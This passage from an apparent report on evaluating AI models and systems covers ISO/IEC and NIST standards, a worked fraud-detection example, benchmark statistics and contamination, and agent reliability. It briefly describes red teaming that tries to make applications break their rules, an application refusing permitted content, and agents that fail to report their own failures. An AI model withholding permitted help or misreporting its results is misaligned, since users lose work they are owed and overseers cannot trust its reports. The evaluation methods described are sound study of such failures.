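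How much the interface matters depends on the claim. Results from a fixed interface give good support to "model A scored higher than model B under these conditions". They give weaker support to "this model can't do the task", because a different interface might bring out the ability. They give little support to "the assistant will work on our wards", because the hospital's system has different instructions, as well as patient records and a filter. An evaluator can test how sensitive a result is to the interface by varying it while keeping the model fixed.

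But an outside evaluator often can't choose the whole interface. Companies commonly package a model with filters and a system prompt and call the whole package a "model". They also title their release documents inconsistently. OpenAI issued a "model card" for GPT-3 but "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept the title "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document describes product-level safety filtering.

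Suppose the specialists who looked for help with pathogens reached the vendor's "model" through such a package, and it refused every request. The refusals might come from the model's training or from a filter in front of it. If they came from a filter, the result doesn't show how the model would respond to somebody who obtained the weights and ran them without it. Sun and colleagues recommend that providers state in their documentation exactly where they consider their model to end. An evaluator's report needs the same statement and a description of the interface.

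### Who is responsible for the output

Sun and colleagues wrote their definitions mainly for regulators, who need to know which company controls which part of a product. They treat the boundary between model and system as a way to establish this. Companies can divide the work differently by contract, as long as someone identifiable is responsible for each duty.

A settlement between Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, and the American Civil Liberties Union treated the parts of Clearview's system separately. It restricted access to the company's database of faceprints but not the recognition algorithm, which the company could still sell without the database. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the settlement restricted a component of the system but not the model. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia instead treated the faceprints themselves as biometric data under privacy law.

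The AlienChat case in China dealt more directly with which part of a product caused its behaviour. AlienChat was a paid-subscription chatbot app that ran on another company's language model. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted its two developers of producing obscene materials for profit, after finding that the chatbot routinely generated large amounts of sexually explicit content.

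The developers argued that the ability to write such content was inherent in the language model and that their app had only exposed it. The prosecution and the court instead pointed to changes in the system prompts, the configuration of the safety constraints and the overall design of the interaction as evidence that the developers had intentionally shaped the chatbot to elicit and sustain explicit conversations. The paper cites a January 2026 *South China Morning Post* report that the developers appealed, so the conviction may not be final.

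Sun and colleagues say that their definitions lead to the same conclusion as the court's, because the developers changed the system's behaviour without modifying the model. This slightly overstates their case, since the definitions can show that a system prompt is the app developer's part of the product, but not that the prompt caused the explicit replies or that anybody intended them. They are more convincing when they describe the main benefit as clarity about what each side has to prove. The defence's claim was about what the model could do, while the prosecution's was about what the finished app regularly did and why, and both could be true.

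An evaluator could help separate the effects of the model from those of the developers' additions by sending the same few hundred opening messages to AlienChat and to the underlying model with its provider's default settings, then counting the explicit replies from each. A large difference would suggest that the developers' additions mattered. If the counts were similar, the defence would have a better argument, although the "bare" model would also be running in a small system, with an interface and settings somebody had chosen.

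## Evaluating a model against criteria and benchmarks

The software around the model needs to stay fixed during a model evaluation. The evaluator usually starts by fixing the version of the model, then chooses criteria, sets aside data that the model hasn't seen, runs the model, scores the outputs and states how uncertain the score is. These steps are easiest to follow with a classifier, a model that sorts items into classes, and ISO and IEC have a technical specification for evaluating classifiers.

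### The specification for classifiers

ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), was still the current edition in June 2026, but a full standard will replace it. The draft, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), is dated 29 May and went to ISO's members for enquiry. As its title suggests, it also covers models that predict a number, group similar items or recommend products.

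The current edition, ISO/IEC (2022), defines evaluation as comparing a model's predictions with the actual labels in the data. This is close to what the Australian guidance calls model evaluation, but much narrower than NIST's concept because it excludes user satisfaction surveys. The definition applies only within a document about classification, so it isn't a general ISO definition of model evaluation.

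ISO/IEC distinguishes two purposes for assessing a model. During design and development, engineers use the assessment to choose settings that improve the model's performance. During verification and validation, they use it to estimate how well the trained model performs. The two purposes need separate data. If engineers try fifty settings and keep the one with the best test score, part of that score is due to luck, so ISO/IEC forbids using any information from the test data to adjust the settings.

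### A fraud detector on 1,000 payments

Suppose a bank wants to evaluate a model that labels card payments as fraudulent or legitimate. Its engineers record the model's exact version, because retraining on newer payments would produce a different model. They also choose metrics and any pass marks before they see the results.

The bank's test set contains 1,000 payments, 100 of which investigators found to be fraudulent. ISO/IEC requires that no test sample also appear in the training data, but removing duplicates isn't enough. In its example, a model learns to tell native from non-native Spanish speakers from recordings. If different recordings of the same person appear in both the training and test sets, the model can recognize the person instead of the accent, and its score will be too high. The bank has the same problem if payments from one stolen card appear in both sets.

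The way data is collected can also let a model get the right answer from an irrelevant feature. ISO/IEC describes a set of pictures in which all the cats are in high resolution and all the dogs are in low resolution, so a model can learn to sort them by resolution. The labels need checking too, because experts may disagree about the right answer, and the quality of the labels limits how well a model can score.

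The engineers then run the model and count four kinds of result:

| | Model flags the payment | Model lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Fraudulent (100)** | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| **Legitimate (900)** | 45 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) |

The usual metrics all come from these counts:

| Metric | Meaning here | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all payments that the model labels correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 935 / 1,000 = 93.5% |
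| Precision | Share of flagged payments that are fraudulent | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 125 = 64% |
| Recall | Share of fraudulent payments that the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 225 = 0.71 |

The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a model that never flags anything would score 90%. It would be right about all 900 legitimate payments but catch no fraud. For this reason, ISO/IEC warns that accuracy alone can mislead when one class is much larger than the other.

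F1 is harder to inflate because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A model that flagged every payment would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average would be 55%, but F1 would be 18%.

F1 still doesn't account for which kind of mistake costs more. Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank $200 and a false alarm costs $5 in staff time. The detector's mistakes then cost $4,225. If a more sensitive model missed only 10 frauds but raised 145 false alarms, its mistakes would cost $2,725, although its accuracy would fall to 84.5%. The bank has to choose its criteria itself, based on what it needs from the model.

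The bank could make the model flag more items without retraining it. Many classifiers give each item a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which an item counts as positive. The threshold isn't a trained parameter, so under Sun and colleagues' definition it belongs to the system. A precision of 64% therefore describes the model at only one threshold. Engineers can show its performance across thresholds by plotting precision against recall. ISO/IEC considers this curve more suitable for unbalanced data than the other common one, which plots recall against the false positive rate.

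Precision also depends on how common fraud is in the test data. If only 10 of the 1,000 payments were fraudulent and the model recognized fraudulent and legitimate payments as well as before, it would catch 8 frauds and raise about 50 false alarms. Its precision would drop from 64% to about 14%. This is one reason ISO/IEC wants test data to represent the intended use.

### How certain are the figures?

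With 1,000 payments, the 95% margin of error on accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points. The margin on recall is about 8 points, because recall depends only on the 100 frauds. With a measured recall of 80%, a bank that promised its regulator at least 75% could not be confident that it had met that target.

Comparing two models takes more care, because the significance of a difference in their scores depends on how often they disagree. Suppose a new version labels 945 of the same payments correctly, ten more than the old one. If the two versions disagree on 90 payments, with the new one right about 50 and the old one right about 40, chance could easily explain the difference. If they disagree on only ten and the new one is right every time, chance is an unlikely explanation. McNemar's test, one of several in the ISO/IEC specification, uses only these disagreements. The specification also covers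 corrections for multiple comparisons, since a team that compares a new model with twenty others will probably find at least one statistically significant difference by chance.

### From labels to benchmarks

The basic procedure for a language model is similar. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of mathematical reasoning, where an evaluator typically collects problems, measures how many the model solves and reports the result. But it is much less obvious what the score measures, because few people buy a chatbot to solve competition problems, whereas the fraud detector is tested on the task the bank wants done.

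NIST's draft AI 800-2, released on 30 January 2026, covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results without a person judging each one. NIST recommends the method particularly to organizations that are short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that it can't meet every objective. The comment period closed on 31 March, and a search found no final version.

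NIST divides the work into defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators document the intended use of the results, the construct (the ability the test is supposed to measure), the choice of benchmark and the test protocol. The hospital's vendor might want to measure "medical knowledge" with an exam. If the vendor documents this instead of reporting only the 91% figure, a buyer can object that drafting discharge letters depends more on summarizing accurately than on medical knowledge.

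The protocol covers how an evaluator runs the model, including the wording of the prompts and how the script extracts answers. These choices matter even more for an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. An agent needs a harness, the software that manages a model's prompts, tools, memory and repeated calls. An evaluator also has to decide what resources the agent may use on a task and when to stop it. If one team allows a model ten attempts to repair a program and another allows a hundred, their scores may differ a great deal even though the model is the same.

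NIST's draft covers agent systems as well as language models, so "benchmark evaluation" is not a synonym for "model evaluation". NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, published guidance on automated evaluation in July 2026. The guidance excludes agents because they raise extra problems with reliability, harnesses and isolated test environments, and it refers readers to NIST's draft for these. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is probably where a buyer needs the most help.

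### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) explains how to calculate the two kinds of accuracy that NIST now distinguishes. Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions, and generalized accuracy is accuracy across similar questions. The two estimates may be similar but have different margins of error.

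Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs. Let *p* be the probability that a model answers a particular question correctly. Benchmark accuracy is the average of *p* over the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is the average over the whole population of similar questions. If an evaluator puts *n* questions to the model *k* times each, the variance of the measured score (the square of its standard error) works out as follows:

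- For benchmark accuracy, it is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), divided by *n* × *k*. This is the randomness in the model's answers.
- For generalized accuracy, it is the same amount plus the variance of *p* between questions, divided by *n*. The extra term reflects the luck of which questions ended up in the test.

Suppose the vendor's medical exam has 200 questions, and the model always gets the same 182 right and the other 18 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 91%, with no margin of error, because another run would give the same result. For generalized accuracy, however, the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 95%, since the model might have scored higher or lower on a different 200 questions. Narrowing that interval would require more questions, not more runs of the same exam.

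Suppose instead that the model has a 91% chance of getting each question right. Every question is then equally hard for it, so asking each one ten times would reduce the margin of error on both kinds of accuracy from about four points to a little over one.

Evaluators often use a simpler method, dividing the spread of the question scores by the square root of *n*. NIST explains in *New Report*, a summary of the paper, that this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. An evaluator who instead uses the narrower interval for benchmark accuracy to support a claim about medical questions in general is overconfident.

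Keller and colleagues propose an alternative, the generalized linear mixed model, which statisticians already use in other fields. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. Fitting this to many language models at once shows which questions are hard for all of them, which the evaluator can use to estimate each model's ability more precisely. This method requires extra assumptions, which the evaluator can partly check against the data.

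The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on 22 advanced language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals. NIST notes that some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In those pairs, one model's higher benchmark score was too little evidence that it would do better on similar questions. This is probably a concern for anyone who chooses between products by their leaderboard rank.

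The analysis also showed that the question writers' difficulty ratings in GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models. NIST leaves open whether people and models find different questions hard or the ratings are wrong even for people.

The same average score can result from different patterns of error. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical arguments are valid. Compared with the logical arguments, the models answered the table problems more consistently when a question was repeated, but their performance varied more from one question to another. A user could learn to avoid the kinds of table question that a model gets wrong, but inconsistent answers to the same question are harder to work around.

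The calculation of generalized accuracy treats the questions as a random sample from a population of similar questions. But benchmark authors usually write or collect whatever questions they can, and nobody has a list of the population. Which questions count as similar is therefore a judgement, and better statistics won't remove this weakness. The interval from 87% to 95% may be a fair estimate of accuracy on other exam questions by the same writers, but it doesn't extend to questions that doctors ask on a ward.

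### Contamination and hidden test data

A margin of error also doesn't help if the test answers were in the model's training data. The bank can keep its test payments out of the training data because it controls both. But developers of language models train on vast amounts of text, much of it from the web, where popular benchmarks and their solutions circulate. Evaluators call this leak of public test sets into training data contamination. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* identifies it as a basic problem of evaluation, along with the difficulty of finding problems that are new to a model.

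Memorized answers can raise a score substantially. For example, a model that would answer 80% of new medical questions correctly might have memorized the answers to 110 of the 200 questions in the exam. It would get those 110 right, plus 72 of the remaining 90, for a total of 182, or 91%. A model that had memorized none of the answers but could answer 91% of new questions correctly would get the same score, so the score alone can't distinguish the two models.

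One remedy is to keep the test secret. In July, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme for this, called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organizations with unpublished data submit a dataset and a task. Developers submit models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment on data that the developers can't see. NIST uses the same data, metrics and scoring for every model, and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

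The programme started with three tests, all of which combine text with images. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives their details:

| Subject | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

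The metrics suit the tasks. Mean squared error penalizes a numerical answer by the square of its distance from the right one, so it penalizes small errors only lightly. A detection cost function weights misses and false alarms separately, as the bank did with its $200 and $5. In an emergency service, missing a fire should presumably carry a much higher penalty than checking a camera unnecessarily.

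AITE launched with results from a single model, and NIST is accepting only a few more models and tests in the programme's first phase. It hopes to offer hundreds eventually. NIST warns in its *FAQs* on the programme that people should not expect similar performance on new tasks, and that publishing a result is not an endorsement.

Other evaluators hide their data for the same reason. In October 2026, Scale AI released results from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with NIST's AI centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that the company therefore made sure the models had never seen these questions. The best models got about 67% right.

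However, outsiders can't check secret questions for bad wording or errors in the answer key, so they have to trust whoever runs the test. Secrecy also protects the test less if developers can submit as often as they like. A developer who never sees the questions can still enter thirty versions of a model and keep the one with the best score. That uses the test to choose the model, which ISO/IEC's rule about test data forbids. Limiting submissions and regularly adding new questions would help with this.

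### What a model score leaves open

Even an uncontaminated score with a correct margin of error doesn't establish how a product will perform. The medical exam gives the model one complete question at a time, whereas a patient's record may be long, contradictory and missing recent test results. The fraud detector's recall of 80% doesn't show whether its alerts will reach anybody in time to stop a payment. Corporate Compliance Insights cautions in an account of NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft that a passing score can create "the wrong kind of confidence". An organization may assume that the test measured what it wants to know about the product when it measured something else.

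A score also does not show that an untested ability is absent. The vendor's exam contains no request to forge a prescription, so a score of 91% or 20% is not evidence of whether the model could forge one. Adding a forgery benchmark would help, but a low score on it could still mean that the model has the ability and the prompts and tools failed to bring it out.

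## Evaluating a deployed system for functional correctness and quality

A deployed AI system can perform better or worse than the model inside it, because other software and people act on the model's output before it has any effect. System evaluation measures the result after they have acted. The bank's fraud detector, which had a recall of 80% and a precision of 64% in the model evaluation, shows how far the results of the two evaluations can differ.

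### The fraud detector in service

Suppose the bank connects the model to its payment system. The model has a fraction of a second to classify each payment. For 10% of payments, it doesn't respond in time and the payment goes through unscreened. When the model flags a payment, a member of staff reviews it and decides whether to block it. The reviewers confirm 90% of the true alarms, but also 20% of the false ones.

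With the same share of fraud as in the test set, 10,000 payments would go through the system like this:

| Stage | Fraudulent payments | Legitimate payments |
|---|---|---|
| Customers and criminals submit | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| The model screens in time | 900 | 8,100 |
| The model flags | 720 | 405 |
| Reviewers block | 648 | 81 |

The system's recall is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 65%, lower than the model's 80%. Its precision is 648 / (648 + 81), or 89%, higher than the model's 64%. The bank could not have calculated either system figure from the model's scores alone.

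Of the 352 frauds that get through, the model misses only 180, timeouts account for 100, and the reviewers miss 72. Even a perfect model would raise the system's recall only to 81%, so at some point the bank would gain more from faster servers than from a better model.

The reviewers release 324 legitimate payments that the model flagged, but they also let through 72 frauds, which cost the bank $14,400 at $200 each. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewers' time, the review saves the bank money only if wrongly blocking a legitimate payment costs it more than about $44.

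Multiplying the three rates also assumes that each stage treats all frauds alike. If timeouts happen mainly at busy hours and criminals prefer those hours, 20% of frauds might escape screening, and recall would fall to 58%. To discover this, the bank has to measure the whole system in use rather than test each part separately, but nobody has labelled those payments in advance. The bank learns about the frauds it missed when customers complain, perhaps weeks later, and some customers never notice, so its first estimate of recall will probably be too high.

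### What ISO/IEC 25010 means by functional correctness

Software engineers had terms for this kind of evaluation before AI systems became common. *Product quality model* (ISO/IEC 25010:2023) divides the quality of a software or hardware product into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety.

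Functional correctness is one of three parts of functional suitability. ISO/IEC defines it as the capability of a product "to provide accurate results when used by intended users". The hospital's assistant has a correctness problem if it copies the wrong dose into a letter. The second part, completeness, concerns whether the functions cover all the specified tasks. The assistant is incomplete if it can't write letters for the children's ward, although the contract includes them. The third part, appropriateness, concerns whether the functions help users accomplish those tasks. A function that makes the doctor confirm the patient's name four times is inappropriate in this sense.

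The 2011 edition instead defined functional correctness as how far a product's results are correct and as precise as they need to be. In the new edition, ISO/IEC defines all the qualities, including learnability and confidentiality, as capabilities of a product. A routine check of correctness therefore assesses a "capability" in this vocabulary, though it doesn't involve looking for unplanned abilities.

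The new definition also mentions users, which raises the question of whether the bank's reviewers are users or part of the product. ISO/IEC lists software, hardware, data and communication infrastructure among the components of a product, but not people, so the reviewers are users. Without them, the product's recall is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The 65% is the recall the bank achieves with the product, which fits better under the separate quality-in-use model, ISO/IEC 25019. That model covers outcomes in a specific context, such as whether users complete their tasks effectively. The words "when used by intended users" could arguably bring the 65% under functional correctness as well. A vendor that quotes a recall figure should say whether it is for the model (80%), the product (72%) or the product together with the bank's staff (65%).

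Another reason the timeouts are hard to classify is that they fall under "time behaviour" in 25010, a part of performance efficiency, yet they reduce the number of frauds the system catches. An evaluator who assigned speed to one team and correctness to another could easily miss the connection.

### Adapting the definition to AI

A payroll program that gets one salary in twenty wrong has a fault that needs repair, but a fraud detector with the same error rate may be working as well as anyone can make it. To account for this difference, *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023) kept the 2011 definition of functional correctness but added a note that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances".

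Because a certain error rate is normal, ISO/IEC asks evaluators to measure both correctness and incorrectness carefully. For classifiers, it refers them to TS 4213, which covers measures such as precision and recall. ISO/IEC does not set an acceptable error rate. The adaptation therefore treats correctness as a matter of degree, and someone has to decide whether the measured level is acceptable.

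ISO/IEC also added several qualities that ordinary software needed less. Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps its level of functional correctness "under any circumstances", including when it receives unfamiliar or hostile inputs. No evaluator can test every circumstance, so a claim of robustness means little unless it lists the ones tested. Intervenability is whether an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm. At the bank, an operator might need a way to switch off the detector if it suddenly starts blocking every payment from one country.

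Functional adaptability, the ability to learn from new data or from the results of earlier actions, is unusual because more of it isn't always better. ISO/IEC warns that a system can reinforce its own uncertain decisions. Suppose the bank retrains its detector every month on the reviewers' verdicts and treats every unflagged payment as legitimate. The frauds the model missed would enter the training data as examples of honest payments, and the next version might miss more frauds like them.

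Anyone who quotes these definitions needs to check the edition. ISO/IEC published 25059 in June 2023, five months before the current edition of 25010, so it builds on the 2011 edition of 25010. The European edition of 25059, ISO/IEC (2024), has the same text. A second edition is in preparation, and voting on the draft closed on 12 March 2026. *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, CEN's European version of the draft, lists alignment with the 2023 edition of 25010 among the main changes. But it keeps the 2011 wording for functional correctness and credits it to clause 4.2.1.2 of the 2023 edition. The 2023 definition is in clause 3.1.2 and is worded differently. This looks like an oversight, and the committee may still correct it.

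### What an evaluator should do

The technical specification TS 25058, *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), gives more practical advice. It recommends that evaluators choose measures to suit the type of problem and the stakeholders' objectives, and that they also measure how unpredictable the system is. Engineers should test the chosen model on new data before deploying the product. They should agree the final settings, such as the threshold for flagging a payment, with the people who run the business. Evaluation continues on live data after deployment.

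ISO/IEC also lists methods for testing functional correctness. The examples in this table are hypothetical:

| Method | When it is useful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic testing | The evaluator knows how outputs should relate to each other, even without knowing the right answer | Reordering the fields of a payment record should not change the verdict |
| Expert panel | The system replaces expert judgement | Fraud investigators review a sample of the system's decisions |
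| Benchmarking | The system replaces an existing approach, or a similar system exists | The bank runs its old rule-based filter on the same payments |
| Scenario testing | Stakeholders can define realistic cases | A customer on holiday buys an expensive laptop |
| Simulation | The system acts physically on its surroundings | A self-driving car parks in a virtual garage |
| Field trial | Conditions in use may differ from those in the test | One branch uses the detector for a month |
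| Risk testing | Somebody has identified a particular risk | A thief splits one large transfer into fifty small ones |

"Benchmarking" has a looser meaning here than elsewhere, since it requires only another system to compare with, not a fixed set of tasks. The field trial is the most likely of the seven methods to reveal the reviewers' mistakes, because it is the only one in which they would do their ordinary work.

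ISO/IEC TS 25058 sets no exact measurements or thresholds, because they vary with the nature of each system. For measures, it refers evaluators to ISO/IEC 25023, a 2016 standard that ISO/IEC (2026) is revising. ISO/IEC marked TS 25058 for revision in July 2025.

Somebody therefore still has to decide how good is good enough. Trenta (2024), in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards*, describes how evaluators in this tradition go from measurements to a verdict. They measure the product, rate each quality and then, if they want an overall result, combine the ratings. The outcome can be a pass or fail, which is sufficient for compliance with technical requirements, or a score, which tells users and industry more. Trenta gives a possible formula for the score:

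*Q* = Σᵢ *W*ᵢ Σⱼ (*M*ᵢⱼ / *B*ᵢⱼ)

*M* is a measured value, *B* is the best known value of that measure, and *W* is the weight of the characteristic the measure belongs to. Suppose the bank gives equal weight to recall, where the best known system reaches 80%, and to the share of payments screened in time, where the best reaches 100%. Its own system scores 0.5 × 65/80 + 0.5 × 90/100, or 0.86. A rival system with 56% recall that screens every payment in time would score almost the same, 0.85, though it lets through nine more frauds in every hundred. A minimum for each characteristic would avoid this problem. The timeouts also count twice against the bank's system, because they have already lowered its recall.

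Trenta is also doubtful about comparing different products. Products that perform the same task may differ in their algorithms, training data and surroundings, which makes their measurements hard to compare or reproduce. An organization can always measure its own product against its own targets. However, a system that keeps learning after deployment changes after it is measured, which is one reason some vendors sell "frozen" devices.

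### Levels of testing, from data to the whole system

The bank would have found its timeouts and its reviewers' mistakes at different levels of testing. *Overview of testing AI systems* (TS 42119-2; ISO/IEC, 2025) sets out six levels, adapting an existing series on software testing. Four are common to all software. The other two, data quality testing and model testing, are specific to AI and typically come between unit testing and integration testing.

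| Level | What engineers test | A question the bank might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Unit testing | Individual pieces of code | Does the currency converter round correctly? |
| Data quality testing | The data behind the model | Do the training payments cover every type of card? |
| Model testing | The AI model | How many of the known frauds does it flag? |
| Integration testing | Components working together | Does the payment system send the amount in the format the model expects? |
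| System testing | The complete system | How many payments time out at the busiest hour? |
| Acceptance testing | Whether the system is acceptable to its users | Can the reviewers tell true alarms from false ones? |

Engineers don't have to put equal effort into every level. ISO/IEC tells them to list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, and choose tests accordingly. A system with several models needs data quality testing and model testing for each of them. Engineers should also repeat the original model tests periodically after deployment, because the data can change. For example, if criminals switch from stolen cards to fake invoices, a fraud detection model's recall may fall even though the software hasn't changed.

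In 2024, Australia's National AI Centre associated functional correctness with system evaluation, but ISO/IEC describes the "functional correctness of the model" as a typical concern of model testing. Readers therefore can't tell from the term alone whether someone evaluated a whole system.

ISO/IEC also defines testing more broadly than NIST does. Its definition includes activities that help people discover a product's properties as well as evaluate them, and some of these activities, such as reviewing a dataset, do not require running anything. An exploratory search for unexpected behaviour fits this definition much more easily than NIST's, which requires a repeatable procedure.

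### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) uses the term "model testing" for what is a system test in ISO/IEC's terms. In the programme's pilot, evaluators tested applications, meaning complete systems based on generative AI, through an interface that the developers provided (NIST, 2025). Model testing is one of the programme's three levels of testing, in which evaluators send the application a fixed set of prompts. The word "model" refers only to this style of testing.

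In red teaming, the second level, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, the third level, people use it for an ordinary purpose and stop when they have what they need. Both groups then fill in questionnaires, and trained annotators judge the conversations.

The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk:

- In TV Spoilers, the application should discuss a series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stand in for private or dangerous information.
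- In Meal Planner, it should respect the user's diet and preferences. This represents the risks of personalization, such as harmful bias.
- In Pathfinder, it should give accurate travel information. This represents the risk that an AI states false information confidently.

An application could break its rules by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content. Counting the second as a failure is sensible because otherwise a TV application that refused every question would get a perfect score for avoiding spoilers.

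Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. When asked whether the application had broken a rule, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times in their first set of judgements. In another 223 cases, they did not reach the question because of an earlier answer. A separate set of calibrated judgements had 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers. Violations made up 29% of the definite answers in the first set and 18% in the calibrated set. The two sets may not cover the same conversations, so this difference doesn't prove that calibration changed the annotators' judgements. The 111 undecided cases suggest that even a simple rule about spoilers or recipes is difficult to apply consistently.

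NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires into scores for risks to validity and reliability, on a scale where 10 is the worst. It published these examples:

| | Application A, Pathfinder | Application B, TV Spoilers | Application C, Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

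In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three levels' scores, so a good result at one level can't compensate for a bad result at another, unlike in Trenta's weighted sum. The worst level was different each time. Testing with fixed prompts alone would have made the travel and TV applications look safer than they did in the other tests.

Surprisingly, the meal planner did worse in model testing, which used eight fixed prompts, than in red teaming, where people were trying to break it. On the single question of whether it had broken a rule, it scored 5.33 in model testing, 4.24 in red teaming and 2.50 in field testing (higher is worse), so mixing different questions into the scores doesn't fully explain the result. The fixed prompts may have been harder. They asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for a user with a nut allergy and for a coeliac patient,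 and one asked for the food "the more raw, the better".

Users and annotators also disagreed at times. In the field tests of the travel application, the score from users' ratings was 1.67, while the annotators' was 3.06. Users may not realize that a bus route is invented, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of functional correctness. For TV spoilers, the users' score was higher than the annotators', at 5.00 compared with 3.58.

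These figures are weak evidence about the applications. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, since each did a different task. The published scores have no margins of error, and NIST plans to measure uncertainty and weight the questions. The pilot does support NIST's own conclusion that the method can combine expert judgements with users' perceptions from several kinds of test.

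### An assessment that each organization designs

The TEVV-Athlon framework, NIST's draft AI 200-2, gives organizations more freedom, because each one designs an assessment around its own objectives. The framework's four stages produce a "TEVV-Athlon", a set of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. The draft includes a constructed example of the method and practical guidance on carrying out the assessment.

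The bank, for instance, might want to measure how much fraud the system prevents and how often it inconveniences honest customers. It could replay last year's payments through the system, run a month's trial at one branch and survey the customers whose payments were blocked. Each would supply evidence the other two lack, much as ARIA's three levels did.

NIST intends the framework to suit anything from a statistical model to an autonomous agent. This flexibility probably makes assessments harder to compare. Two banks could each complete a TEVV-Athlon without measuring anything in common, so a buyer would need to read what each assessment contained. In a comment period that closed on 6 October 2026, NIST asked whether some kinds of evaluation don't fit the framework.

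### Average success and consistency

A well-designed trial can still mislead if the evaluator reports only an average. This matters particularly for agents, because their mistakes can take effect before anyone checks them. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarizes a study of agent reliability by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeated each task five times and calculated twelve measures of reliability.

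The team found that the same agent often gets different results on the same task under identical conditions. Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 refund requests five times, and both succeed 70% of the time. The first always completes the same 70 requests and always fails on the other 30. The second has a 70% chance of completing each request on every attempt, so it is likely to complete only about 17 requests all five times, since 0.7⁵ is 0.168.

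A company can send the first agent's 30 difficult requests to its staff, but it can't predict which requests the second will get wrong. The second agent has an advantage if somebody notices each failure and retries the request, since a second or third attempt will usually succeed. But according to Princeton University researchers, most agents can't tell which tasks they will complete and which they will fail, so the agent is unlikely to report its own failures.

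The study divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety, which includes how much harm the agent's failures do. Agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a server that did not respond, but failed when somebody reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. On τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. These were found by reading the full records of the agents' actions, because a refund to the wrong customer and a badly formatted reply count as the same kind of failure in a final accuracy score.

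Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks. Errors in the benchmark's answer keys also made some agents look overconfident when they were right. When the researchers used only tasks with verified answers, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. Agents built on the stronger models of 2026 may be more consistent. The distinction between accuracy and reliability doesn't depend on these results, because the two refund agents were defined to have the same average.

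How much consistency an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. The researchers suggest that 90% accuracy may be enough for an agent that assists a person but too little for one that acts alone. An evaluator should also measure how well the person checks the work. The bank's reviewers removed four-fifths of the false alarms but also overruled one in ten true alarms.

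## Evaluating capabilities, including unplanned and dangerous ones

The bank bought its fraud detector for one job, so it could decide in advance what to measure. The hospital's assistant contains a general-purpose language model, which can do far more than draft letters. Some of its other abilities, like writing limericks, are harmless, but others, like forging a prescription request, could matter more to the hospital than the letters do. People use the term "capability evaluation" for both narrow and very broad searches for a model's abilities.

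### What counts as a capability

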